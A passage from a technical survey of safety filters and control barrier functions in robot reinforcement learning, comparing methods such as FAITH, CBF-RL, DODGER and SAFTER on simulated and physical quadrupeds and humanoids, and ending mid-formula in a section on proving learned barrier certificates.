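The weight λ is easier to set than a reward penalty because it doesn't enter the task policy's reward and can be very large without teaching the robot to stand still. When Zhang and colleagues doubled λ's final value, both of their simpler test robots stayed 100% safe and one lost about 7% of its return. When they cut it to a quarter, the braking robot was safe in only 0.01% of runs.

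The trained filter corrects an action with one pass through a network. Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling 1,025 actions at each step and taking the nearest one that the critic accepted. This search was 18 times slower than the filter and no safer.

### When no action is safe

A projection has no solution if every action fails the test, but the filter's loss still has a minimum. Suppose the predicted harm in the example is a + 1.5, so that even a = −1 leaves a harm of 0.5. The loss is then lowest at a = 0.6 − λ/2, or at the limit of −1 if that value is below it. With λ = 0.8 the filter outputs 0.2, and with λ = 3.2 or more it outputs −1, the least harmful action available. The filter therefore needs no separate recovery policy or switching rule to change from avoiding harm to reducing it.

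Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of the lowest-loss action exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions. In the example D is 2, so λ = 100 limits the excess to 0.04. The bound is much looser for a robot with many joints. If each of 29 joint commands ranged from −1 to 1, D² would be 116, and the same λ would allow an excess of 1.16. The bound applies only to the harm the critic predicts, and that prediction may be wrong.

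### Training the task policy through the filter

The task policy learns with PPO from the task reward alone. It proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and PPO credits the resulting reward to the proposed action. Training therefore treats the filter as part of the environment, as if the robot were physically unable to make certain movements.

Suppose a robot can take an unsafe shortcut for a reward of 5, take a safe detour for 3, or stop for 1. The filter replaces the shortcut with stopping, the safe action nearest to it. A policy trained without the filter learns to propose the shortcut, so it receives only 1 once the filter is added. If the filter is present during training, the policy receives 1 for proposing the shortcut and 3 for proposing the detour, so it learns to propose the detour.

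Oh and colleagues prove that training through a perfect, or least restrictive, filter can reach the best return that any safe policy achieves. Let φ(s, a) be the filter's output for proposal a. The best return in the filtered environment satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward and s′ follows from the filtered action. As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions, because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. The maximum is therefore the same as a maximum over safe actions only. That is the equation for the best safe policy, and discounting ensures that it has only one solution. A policy within some small amount ε of the best return in the filtered environment is likewise within ε of the best safe return.

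Both properties of the filter are necessary. In the example, if the filter also replaced the detour with stopping, the best return would fall to 1, and if it allowed the shortcut, the robot would be unsafe. The choice of which safe action replaces an unsafe one doesn't affect the best return, because a policy can achieve that return without choosing any unsafe actions.

The theorem does not cover how fast the policy learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a difficulty called action aliasing. If the highest safe speed is 0.2, the filter reduces proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2, and both earn the same reward, so the policy gets no signal that 0.5 was closer to being safe. A common remedy, which FAITH does not use, is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

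### Tests of the theorem in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with the simulated Car robot on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained SAC with two kinds of filter. One used a learned safety value to decide whether to allow the proposed action. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. For comparison, they trained CPO and plain SAC, with each SAC episode ending at the first violation.

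The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The filter using the learned value allowed some, but fewer than CPO or plain SAC. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the returns of the other methods. On the circle task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster, probably because the car wasted less time near the wall.

However, the violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, and Oh and colleagues do not count collisions from that stage. The filter can serve many tasks without being retrained for each one, but somebody still has to train it first where collisions are harmless. The walls and pillars also stayed in the same places, whereas Safety Gym normally rearranges its hazards for every episode.

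The simulating filter could guarantee safety because a stationary car is safe and the simulator predicted its motion exactly. A humanoid that stops its joints in the middle of a step may fall. The learned value doesn't need a safe stopping state, but it is approximate. Calculating the largest safe set exactly is practical for up to about six state variables, while the car's observations contain 40 or 72 numbers.

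A learned filter can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one, and either error violates the theorem's premise. FAITH also violates this premise because its filter keeps changing while the task policy trains. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the theorem as a property of the ideal filter and claim no formal guarantee for their trained one. *Turning Safety into Competence* lists the effect of filter errors on such guarantees as an open question.

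### A braking robot and a car

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a robot that moves along a line with limited acceleration, as in the braking example. It must stay between −1 and +1, but its reward is highest at −2 and +2. The best safe policy drives toward an edge and brakes just in time. They compared FAITH with four alternatives:

- PPO with a penalty for harm in the reward;
- a multiplier method that limits the safety value rather than the average cost;
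- an adaptation of CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing harm;
- a barrier computed from a reduced-order model that ignores the acceleration limit.

The results for each method come from three training runs, using the safest of three late versions from each run. From feasible starts, FAITH was safe in every episode and had a higher return than any other safe method. Its return of −220.6 was close to the exact optimal controller's −219.4. Changing the penalty method's weight traded return against safety, the multiplier method's results varied greatly between training runs, and the alternating method crossed the boundary.

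About one start in twelve was infeasible because the robot was already moving too fast to stop in time. Full braking from these starts gives an average overshoot of 0.15, and FAITH averaged 0.1499. A penalty weight of 100 did equally well, so a heavy penalty can also teach a robot to brake when a violation is unavoidable.

On the Car-Circle task, FAITH had no violations, while every other method had some. The published percentages are consistent with 128 test episodes for each of three training runs, or 384 in total. A robot that had violations in 0.8% of episodes would still complete all 384 without one about one time in twenty.

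The following table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues changed parts of FAITH on this task.

| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full FAITH | 19.2 | 100% |
| New task policy trained through the finished filter | 18.5 | 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No training runs under the backup policy | 18.2 | 97.7% |
| Numerical search instead of the filter network | 18.8 | 96.9% |

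Training through the filter more than doubled the return, even though the theorem's premise did not hold exactly. It also improved safety slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy unaware of the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the stored data and make a good filter harder to learn. The second row supports the idea of training a filter once and reusing it, although the new policy here learned the same task.

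### Penalties and multipliers in a contest between robots

*Turning Safety into Competence* reports a larger comparison on simulated Unitree Go2 quadrupeds. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2-by-3-metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the task policy through that filter. They also trained policies with other methods and tested each with and without the same filter. The table's figures are averages over five training runs.

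| Training method | Won, no filter | Safe, no filter | Won, with filter | Safe, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the filter | not tested | not tested | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Multiplier | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |

Adding the filter after training made every policy safer, and the multiplier policy became slightly safer than the one trained with the filter. But the added filter barely increased these policies' win rates. In a version where one robot attacks and the other defends, it reduced the win rate of the policy trained with early termination from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. Policies that had never trained with the filter kept proposing actions that the filter had to override.

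With each policy, a robot also played against a person ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. The policy trained through the filter stayed safe in eight games as attacker and nine as defender, compared with three and five for the penalty policy and two and six for the multiplier policy. CPO was unsafe in all ten games as attacker and safe in all ten as defender, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the person. Only the policy trained through the filter had the filter during these games, so the results don't separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training through it.

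### The humanoid near protected regions

For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues define harm as the greatest depth to which any of the robot's 31 body parts enters a protected region. Each region has a boundary on the floor and extends upward without limit. The robot senses the boundaries with 64 simulated laser beams. Falling does not count as harm, because the aim is to protect people rather than the robot. The reward includes separate penalties for contact forces, which are largest for the head and hands.

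In one task, the robot follows a walking command near protected regions. The other task adds a push at the start. The baseline is a policy trained without safety terms, used either alone or with a reduced-order barrier. The barrier treats the robot as a point with a body radius of 0.4 metres and corrects only its velocity command. With a gain of 0, it blocks any movement toward a protected region.

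The table shows results over 4,096 episodes per task. The last column gives the average deepest intrusion in the pushed episodes where every method failed.

| Method | Walking, safe | Walking, return | Pushed, safe | Pushed, return | Deepest intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
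| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and entered a protected region in 2 of 4,096 episodes. The simple barrier with a gain of 1 came close, with practically the same return and 12 intrusions. However, the designer has to find that gain by testing, and a gain of 1 was a poor choice when the robot was pushed.

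Under pushes, FAITH had about 38 fewer intrusions than the best barrier, though the difference could be due to chance. Its return was 31% lower because it often let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the region. A barrier that corrects only the walking command cannot control where the robot falls. FAITH's control over falls may explain why its intrusions were shallower when every method failed, although they also varied more between episodes.

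Zhang and colleagues left the penalty, multiplier and alternating methods out of the humanoid tests because the methods performed poorly on this robot, but give no figures. The barrier's walking policy also never trained through its filter, so part of FAITH's advantage may come from training through a filter rather than from the learned critic.

The same networks ran on a physical G1 beside boxes that stood in for a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance and stayed clear. After a strong one, it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. Zhang and colleagues report no success rates for these demonstrations and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays. Their measure of harm excludes impact force, so a light touch counts as worse than a hard blow if it reaches deeper into the region.

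### Corrections from a formula

Two other designs from 2026 replace the filter network with a formula. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train critics to predict whether a quadruped will avoid a failure, such as a fall, over the next half second. If the proposed action falls short of a barrier-like condition by an amount c, the correction is

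a = a_prop + c · g / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ),

where g is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, σ is the disagreement among five critics and λ is a fixed weight. Greater disagreement makes the correction smaller. With their weight of 1,000, this matters only where g is almost zero and the formula would otherwise produce a huge correction. An extra training loss also pulls the policy's proposals toward the corrected actions.

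In simulation, this filter kept the robot going more often under noise and pushes than plain PPO or PPO with a neural barrier. The filter was too cautious when it looked one second ahead. Ju and colleagues did not test the filter on a physical robot. Their critic classified only 62% of episodes correctly on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler model of a quadruped, with a position, a heading and a velocity command that a separate walking policy follows. Its filter checks whether the robot could still stop without a collision by testing the stopping path against 120 laser readings at 20 moments over the next four seconds. The filter combines the results into one condition and uses a formula to find the smallest correction that satisfies it.

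They trained this system on five maps and tested it on three new ones with increasingly different obstacles. It succeeded in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of episodes, compared with 69.0%, 48.4% and 33.8% for a similar filter that checked only the present moment. On a physical Go2, the system completed 22 of 30 runs on one layout and 23 of 30 on another, while the best alternative on each completed 19 and 5.

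Unlike FAITH, this system trains its policy by backpropagating through the correction formula. When the filter is active, it cancels any change to the proposal that would make the action less safe, so the exact gradient excludes that direction. When Cinun and Hu trained a version whose gradient ignored this cancellation but left the filter unchanged, success on the hardest map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Removing the penalty for large corrections raised success there to 76.2% but lowered it on the easiest map to 95.6%. This penalty, the usual remedy for action aliasing, can therefore make a policy less robust on unfamiliar maps.

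Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps the simplified robot safe if it acts continuously, but on the robot it acts ten times a second. The proof also does not cover moving obstacles, objects hidden from the laser, or errors in how the legs follow the command.

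## Using the safety filter only during training

Zhang and colleagues keep FAITH's filter running for as long as the robot operates. Other designers use a filter only during training, then let the policy control the robot alone. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for this in *CBF-RL*. A filter that solves an optimisation problem at every control step uses computing time, which is scarce on a humanoid. It also needs accurate estimates of where the robot and the obstacles are, but real sensors are noisy. Finally, a policy that has learned nothing about the barrier can become too cautious when a filter corrects it.

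### Correcting actions and penalising the correction

The filter in CBF-RL works on a reduced-order model, such as a point whose velocity v the policy chooses. If a is the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest, the barrier rule dh/dt ≥ −κh becomes a · v ≥ −κh. When the proposed velocity v_prop fails this test, the filter returns

v = v_prop + c · a / ‖a‖², with c = −κh − a · v_prop.

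Here c is how far the proposal falls short of the rule. With only one constraint, this formula is the exact solution of the quadratic program, so the filter can correct thousands of simulated robots at once without running an optimiser. For example, if h is the distance to an obstacle half a metre away and κ is 1, then c is 0.3 for a proposed approach speed of 0.8 metres per second, and the filter reduces the speed to 0.5.

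Whenever the filter intervenes, the policy also receives the extra reward

−c + exp(−‖v − v_prop‖² / σ²) − 1.

The first part is a barrier penalty of the kind used in reward shaping, which *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) applies without a filter to vehicles at an intersection. The rest penalises the size of the correction and never falls below −1. With σ = 0.5, the example gives −0.3 + 0.70 − 1 = −0.60. In the navigation test below, the program multiplies this by 100, so the policy loses 60 points. A step of full-speed progress adds 20 points and a collision subtracts only 1, so the policy learns about safety almost entirely from the barrier terms.

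### From continuous motion to simulator steps

The barrier rule describes continuous motion, but a simulator moves the robot in straight steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that a point under the filter satisfies, after k steps,

h(s_k) ≥ (1 − κΔt)^k h(s_0) − μ / (κΔt).

Without the last term, this is the discrete barrier rule with α = κΔt, applied k times. The constant μ is the largest error that a single step can introduce because h curves while the step is straight. μ shrinks faster than Δt, so the last term approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

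For example, a robot might have to stay inside a round arena with a radius of 2 metres while its policy always drives along the edge at 1 metre per second. Each straight step carries the robot slightly outward. Once it is outside, the filter adds inward velocity, and the two effects balance. With κ = 1, the robot settles 2.5 millimetres outside the edge if steps last 0.01 seconds, and 25 millimetres outside if they last 0.1 seconds. Yang and colleagues note that simulators for reinforcement learning typically use steps of 0.01 seconds or less.

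The theorem assumes a smooth h, but the navigation test uses the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall as h, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally near. At a kink, the robot can spend one step moving away from one obstacle and toward another before the filter responds, though short steps keep this error small too. A larger limitation is that the theorem applies only while the filter is on, so it proves nothing about the policy after the filter is removed.

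### Removing the filter

To measure the effect of removing the safety filter, Yang and colleagues used a point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in a square room. They trained four policies and tested them in 1,000 random rooms. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
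| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. Training had not discouraged unsafe velocities, because the filter always corrected them before they did any harm. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) had already warned of this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 policies with various monitors or none, tested them with the monitor on and off, and concluded that training with a monitor always risks making the policy dependent on it.

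The barrier reward evidently accounts for most of the improvement. Training with the filter as well as the reward raised unaided success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 rooms. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, typically 20% of its top speed. With the filter turned off, the policy trained with both the reward and the filter then succeeded in 91.7% of rooms, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained on the reward alone. The filter also sped up learning and prevented collisions during training, which would matter a great deal if the robot had to learn outside a simulator.

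Even the best policy paid for losing its filter. Its failures rose from 10 in 1,000 rooms to 73.

### A humanoid on stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the legs of a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a different reduced-order model for each task. For obstacle avoidance, the model is a point with a velocity, and h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the program treats as a cylinder. (As printed, the reward for this task has a sign error that would penalise the robot for moving away from the obstacle.) For stairs, the model is the position of the swinging foot, and h is the horizontal distance from the foot to the face of the next step, so the foot doesn't hit the step as long as h stays positive.

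The policies ran on a physical G1 without a filter or further training. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into obstacles, it changed its velocity and went around them. It climbed stairs without seeing them, inferring their height and depth from its joints and body motion. It went up and down steps 30 centimetres high, about twice the height of the other stairs in the tests, while a policy trained without the barrier clipped the step and stumbled. It also climbed several outdoor staircases. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the physical robot, so these runs show that the method can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

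### Letting the policy act on its own errors

*DODGER* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) accepts the aim of CBF-RL but objects to its training method. Because the robot executes the corrected action, it learns from the states that the filter leads to. Suppose a policy tends to approach obstacles at 0.8 metres per second and the filter always slows the robot down in time. The robot is then never 10 centimetres from an obstacle at that speed, so the policy never practises the swerve or hard braking that such a state requires. Without the filter, one bad decision can put the robot in that state.

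The result of 38.7% for filter-only training fits this objection. The objection applies less to the full version of CBF-RL, because the barrier reward penalises the policy for the actions it proposed, and that policy kept most of its success without the filter. But the policy still learns only that a proposed action was bad, not what would have happened if the action had been carried out.

In DODGER, the simulated robot executes the policy's own action. The program also calculates the corrected action, but uses it only to compute a penalty that grows with the distance between the two actions. Unlike CBF-RL, DODGER does not protect the robot during training, so training should take place in a simulator.

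The navigation policy outputs forward and sideways accelerations and a turning rate ten times a second. A separate, pretrained walking policy turns the resulting velocity commands into leg movements. The navigation policy's network uses graph attention, as DGPPO does, to handle a varying number of obstacles. During training it observes up to ten obstacles at a time within 5 metres.

### A barrier that depends on relative velocity

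CBF-RL's tests used only fixed obstacles. Among moving people, the barrier function h also has to account for relative velocity. A common choice, the collision-cone barrier, forbids every relative velocity that points at the obstacle, however far away the obstacle is. A robot moving slowly toward a person on the far side of a hall would violate this constraint.

DODGER uses a barrier that Park, Kim and Panagou (2025), in *Beyond Collision Cones*, designed to be less restrictive. Let u be the speed at which the robot and the obstacle approach each other, w their relative speed sideways, and ‖v‖ their total relative speed. Then

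h = k₁d + k₂d · w² / ‖v‖ − u, with d = √(D² − r²),

where D is the distance between their centres, r is the sum of their radii, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. If the obstacle is coming straight at the robot, w is zero and the closing speed may be at most k₁d. This is the same kind of speed limit that Moon and colleagues use for an object approaching a wall. Sideways motion raises the limit, because the two are then more likely to miss each other. The boundary of the safe velocities is a parabola that changes shape with distance and speed.

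For instance, suppose a person is 2.5 metres away, r = 0.7 and both constants are 0.25, so that d is 2.4. If the robot and the person approach head-on at 1 metre per second, h is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If they also move sideways relative to each other at 1 metre per second, h rises to 0.02 and the motion counts as safe.

Park, Kim and Panagou prove that this is a valid control barrier function for a car-like vehicle with limited acceleration and steering. Their proof assumes that the vehicle always moves forward at some minimum speed, stays a certain distance from obstacles, and knows the exact state of every obstacle, each of which moves at constant velocity. The proof does not apply to DODGER because a humanoid can stop and sidestep, and people change direction. During DODGER's training, the filter's quadratic program had a solution in 99.6% of cases, and the filter relaxed the constraints in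 the rest.

The choice of barrier affected what the policy learned. When Park, Lee and colleagues switched to the collision-cone barrier, the robot reached its goal in only 23% of episodes and ran out of time in 76%. A distance barrier, extended to account for acceleration, produced a successful policy, but that policy commanded turns near the maximum rate 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the parabolic barrier. The researchers point out that when the robot heads straight for an obstacle, turning has no effect on the distance version of the rule.

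### Smaller rewards after a violation

DODGER also penalises constraint violations by shrinking rewards, a method adapted from Constraints as Terminations (Chane-Sane et al., 2024). At each step, the program computes a number δ, which is zero if the action satisfies every constraint and grows with the largest violation, up to 0.25. It then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended there with probability δ. The episode actually continues, so the simulated robot still encounters the consequences of the violation.

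A violation half the reference size gives δ = 0.125. After ten such steps in a row, which take one second, later rewards count for only 26% of their value, so a shortcut that breaks the barrier rule for that long is rarely worthwhile.

Applied to penalties, however, the same factor would do harm. A collision costs the policy 55 points. If ten violations came before it, the factor would reduce this to about 14, so the most reckless approaches would lead to the cheapest collisions. Park and colleagues therefore split the critic into two parts. One predicts the sum of future positive rewards, and its training target is

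(1 − δ)(R⁺ + γV⁺(next state)).

The other predicts the sum of future penalties, including the penalty for differing from the filter, and its target has no such factor. PPO then updates the policy using the sum of the advantages from both parts.

### The learned risk region and the training time

To check what the critic had learned, Park and colleagues used a simulated car that always drives at 1 metre per second and can only steer. The car has three state variables, few enough for a solver to compute the exact unsafe set around a round obstacle. They compared this set with the states for which the penalty critic predicted a total below −0.5, averaging over five training runs.

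| Method | Share of the unsafe set covered | Safe states wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | 94.7% | 8.9% |
| CBF-RL | 71.2% | 18.5% |

Both columns are percentages of the unsafe set's size. A different threshold could have raised CBF-RL's coverage, but only by including more safe states, and CBF-RL already included twice as many as DODGER. The solver's unsafe set contains the states from which the car cannot avoid violating the parabolic barrier, which is a stricter standard than avoiding a collision. The test is also indirect, because only the policy controls the robot after training, and it may still enter unsafe states even if the critic classifies them correctly.

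The second comparison used a full simulation of the G1. The final stage of training had 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 metres per second, and Park and colleagues considered a policy trained once it succeeded in 95% of test episodes. DODGER reached that rate after 114 million steps. One version of CBF-RL, which penalised only the most dangerous obstacle at each moment, needed 277 million. A second version, which added up the penalties for all obstacles, reached only 72.3% by the time training stopped at 600 million. With obstacles moving at up to 0.8 metres per second, DODGER needed 536 million steps, while the two CBF-RL versions ended at 88.5% and 0.4% after 1.2 billion.

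The DODGER team made these comparisons itself and had to adapt CBF-RL to a task that its designers had not attempted. The two adaptations performed very differently, so the details of the adaptation matter, and a version by CBF-RL's designers might do better than either. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce similar comparisons in safe reinforcement learning, they found uneven conditions, such as careful tuning of the new method but not of its rivals. After they corrected for these, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Park and colleagues did give all three methods the same training set-up, but that set-up may suit DODGER better than CBF-RL. They also do not report repeated training runs for the humanoid.

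### A negative barrier value without a collision

Park and colleagues also ran DODGER's policy on a physical G1 without the safety filter. The robot used lidar to detect five people moving around it as it walked to a goal. It reached the goal without touching anyone, although h fell below zero three times on the way.

Two of these dips came from perception errors. The detector first mistook two people standing close together for one large obstacle. As its estimate of the obstacle's size changed, the obstacle appeared to move, although the people were almost still. After they separated, the detector was slow to detect two people, and then one of them briefly appeared to approach the robot. The third dip came from a person walking at an estimated 0.9 metres per second, faster than any obstacle in training.

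The earlier example shows how easily this can happen. If the robot and a person 2.5 metres away are both standing still, h is 0.6. If the person's estimated position then jumps 10 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second, the apparent closing speed is 1 metre per second and h drops to about −0.4, although the distance has hardly changed. In the G1 test, too, d stayed positive throughout, so the estimated outlines of the robot and the people never overlapped.

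A negative h also means less here than in the braking example, because the parabolic barrier limits the closing speed even when the robot could stop from a higher speed. A robot can therefore violate the barrier and still have plenty of room to stop.

A runtime filter would have responded to all three dips. In the two false alarms, it might have made the robot brake or swerve unnecessarily, possibly toward someone else. The policy receives the same faulty velocities, but it was trained with noisy observations and can learn not to overreact to them. The fast walker was a real hazard that the policy had not encountered in training, so a filter might have helped there. The policy coped with it in this run, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would.

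### What the filter adds when it stays on

In a later project from the CBF-RL group, *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) measured more directly how useful a filter is when perception is poor. They trained a simulated G1 to dodge balls with its whole body, and tried two barrier rewards. The lighter one penalises the robot when the ball approaches a body part too fast. The stronger one compares the policy's joint movements with a filter's, and this filter can also stay on after training. The table shows the percentage of throws that the robot dodged without falling, when it had to walk back to its place between throws.

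| What the policy observes | No barrier | Lighter barrier | Stronger barrier | Stronger barrier, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ball position and velocity | 96 | 93 | 95 | 98 |
| Fixed camera on the head | 86 | 89 | 76 | 90 |
| Camera that follows the ball | 92 | 94 | 90 | 95 |

With the fixed camera, the policy trained with the stronger barrier did worse than the one trained without a barrier. Yang, Li and Ames suggest that the policy could not learn to satisfy a condition that depends on details of the ball's flight it could not observe. Keeping the filter on after training raised the success rate from 76% to 90%, but the filter used the ball's exact position and velocity from the simulator, which the real robot doesn't have. They therefore ran the policy trained with the lighter barrier on a physical G1 without a filter, and it dodged 19 of 20 throws. With only 20 throws, the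 true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

A lack of accurate measurements is a better reason than computing time to remove a filter after training. CBF-RL's filter is a one-line formula that any robot could evaluate at every step. DODGER's filter solves a small quadratic program, but only for a few obstacles and a policy that acts ten times a second.

Without a filter, however, nothing checks the policy's output in an unfamiliar situation. A barrier formula still applies to unanticipated arrangements of obstacles, provided the measurements are right, whereas a network's response to them may be arbitrary. In the navigation test, where the filter had exact positions, removing it caused seven times as many failures. Park and colleagues do not report how DODGER's policy performs with the filter left on, so it is unclear whether false alarms would hurt performance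 among real pedestrians more than genuine corrections would help it.

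## Proving a learned certificate and repairing it after deployment

A safety filter protects the robot only if a safe action exists whenever the filter needs one. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers on barrier functions assume this instead of proving it. In its simplest form, the reasoning Kim criticises is circular, because it assumes that some controller keeps the robot in the safe set forever and then concludes that the robot stays in the safe set under that controller.

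### Distance to the wall as a barrier

Kim distinguishes candidate barriers from valid ones. A function h is a candidate if the robot is outside every hazard whenever h is non-negative. A candidate is valid if, at every state where h is non-negative, at least one action within the robot's limits satisfies the barrier rule. Distance to the nearest obstacle is always a candidate, but it is usually not valid for a robot with momentum.

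In the braking example, let h be only the distance from the wall, 1 − p. The robot at p = 0.5 with speed 1.2 then has h = 0.5 and counts as safe, although it can no longer stop in time. A theorem that assumes a controller can keep h non-negative from every state that counts as safe does not apply to this robot, because no such controller exists. Kim's example is a robot that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light, which the same assumption would also make safe.

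Engineers often try to fix this by applying the barrier rule twice, first to the distance and then to the speed limit that results. With a gain of κ both times, this gives

v ≤ κ(1 − p) and a ≤ κ²(1 − p) − 2κv.

The first condition is the speed limit that Moon and colleagues use. It can require more braking than the robot can produce, so the pair is still only a candidate. One remedy Kim describes is to claim safety for fewer states, for instance by capping the robot's speed. A robot moving at exactly κ(1 − p) has to brake at a rate of κv, and a robot at the same speed but farther from the wall can brake more gently. The robot can therefore always obey the limit if κ times its top speed is at most 1.

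Kim tested a double rule of this kind on a simulated robot that could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and had to drive among ten round obstacles. The table shows what percentage of 100 runs included a collision.

| Gain | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

A high gain requires harsher corrections, which can exceed the robot's braking limit. At every setting, the optimiser failed to find a permitted action in at most 8% of runs, so most of the collisions happened without that warning. Kim does not treat a hundred runs without a collision as proof that a setting is valid, though a single collision shows that it is invalid.

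### Robots that are safe when they stand still

Many demonstrations avoid this difficulty by using a robot that can stop instantly. If the command sets the robot's velocity directly, a zero command keeps it still, so among fixed obstacles every collision-free position is safe. Kim calls such systems passively safe. They include robot arms whose built-in controller follows commanded joint speeds, if we ignore the arm's inertia. The point robot in CBF-RL's navigation test is another example.

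In Kim's simulations, a velocity-controlled point and a three-joint arm never collided under either the barrier rule or a crude constraint that only kept the next step clear of obstacles. With the accelerating robot, a similar constraint led to collisions in 87 to 93% of runs. Experiments on a velocity-controlled robot are therefore a weak test of a theorem about general dynamics.

Standing still is not always safe among moving obstacles, because a person can walk into a stationary robot. Kim trained two PPO policies for a velocity-controlled robot in a crowd, one with a barrier reward modelled on CBF-RL's, and ran each with and without a safety filter. Without the filter, among 20 moving obstacles, the plain policy collided in 19.4% of 500 episodes and the policy with the barrier reward in 15.6%. The filter reduced these rates to 10.8% and 9.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to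 the robot's speed limit, which can make it impossible to satisfy the constraints for several obstacles at once, and to errors that arise because the filter acts only ten times a second.

### From sampled states to every state

A proof has to cover infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many individually. Checking a finite grid can still be enough if there is a known limit on how fast the checked quantity changes. Let g(s) be the amount by which state s satisfies its condition, and suppose that g changes by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between states. If every state lies within distance η of a grid point, and g is at least Lη at every grid point, then g is nonnegative at every state.

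For example, take the robot that multiplies its position p by 0.8 at each step, with the barrier h = 0.25 − p² and α = 0.1. The amount by which it satisfies the barrier rule is

g(p) = h(0.8p) − 0.9h(p) = 0.025 + 0.26p².

For |p| ≤ 0.5, the slope of g is at most 0.26. With eleven grid points spaced 0.1 apart, every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the required margin is 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.013. At all eleven points g is at least 0.025, which exceeds this margin, so the eleven checks prove the rule for every position in the interval, which no number of sampled runs could do.

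As with Chang and Gao's cells, this quickly becomes impractical as state variables are added. A grid with 40 points per variable has 1,600 points for two variables and about 3 × 10²² for 14. At a billion checks a second, the larger grid would take about 850,000 years. The margin also has to grow, because the centre of a grid cell is farther from its corners in higher dimensions.

A large L can require a very fine grid even in two dimensions. For a learned system, L depends on how steeply the certificate, the policy and the dynamics change. Suppose that h changes by at most 10 per unit, the policy by at most 5, and the next state by at most 1.2 per unit of change in state or action. The simplest bound on L for the barrier rule is then 10 × (1.2 × (1 + 5) + 0.9) = 81. If the condition holds with a margin of 0.01, every state must lie within 0.01 / 81, or about 0.00012, of a grid point. The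 true L may be far smaller, but a smaller bound must be established before the proof can use it.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the number of points by spacing them unevenly. They need no equations of motion, only a bound L for the dynamics and recorded single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. In two dimensions, they connect the recorded states into triangles and let h be linear on each triangle. Such a function is equivalent to a neural network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. An optimiser then chooses the value of h at every corner, subject to

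h(next) ≥ γh(now) + bLc,

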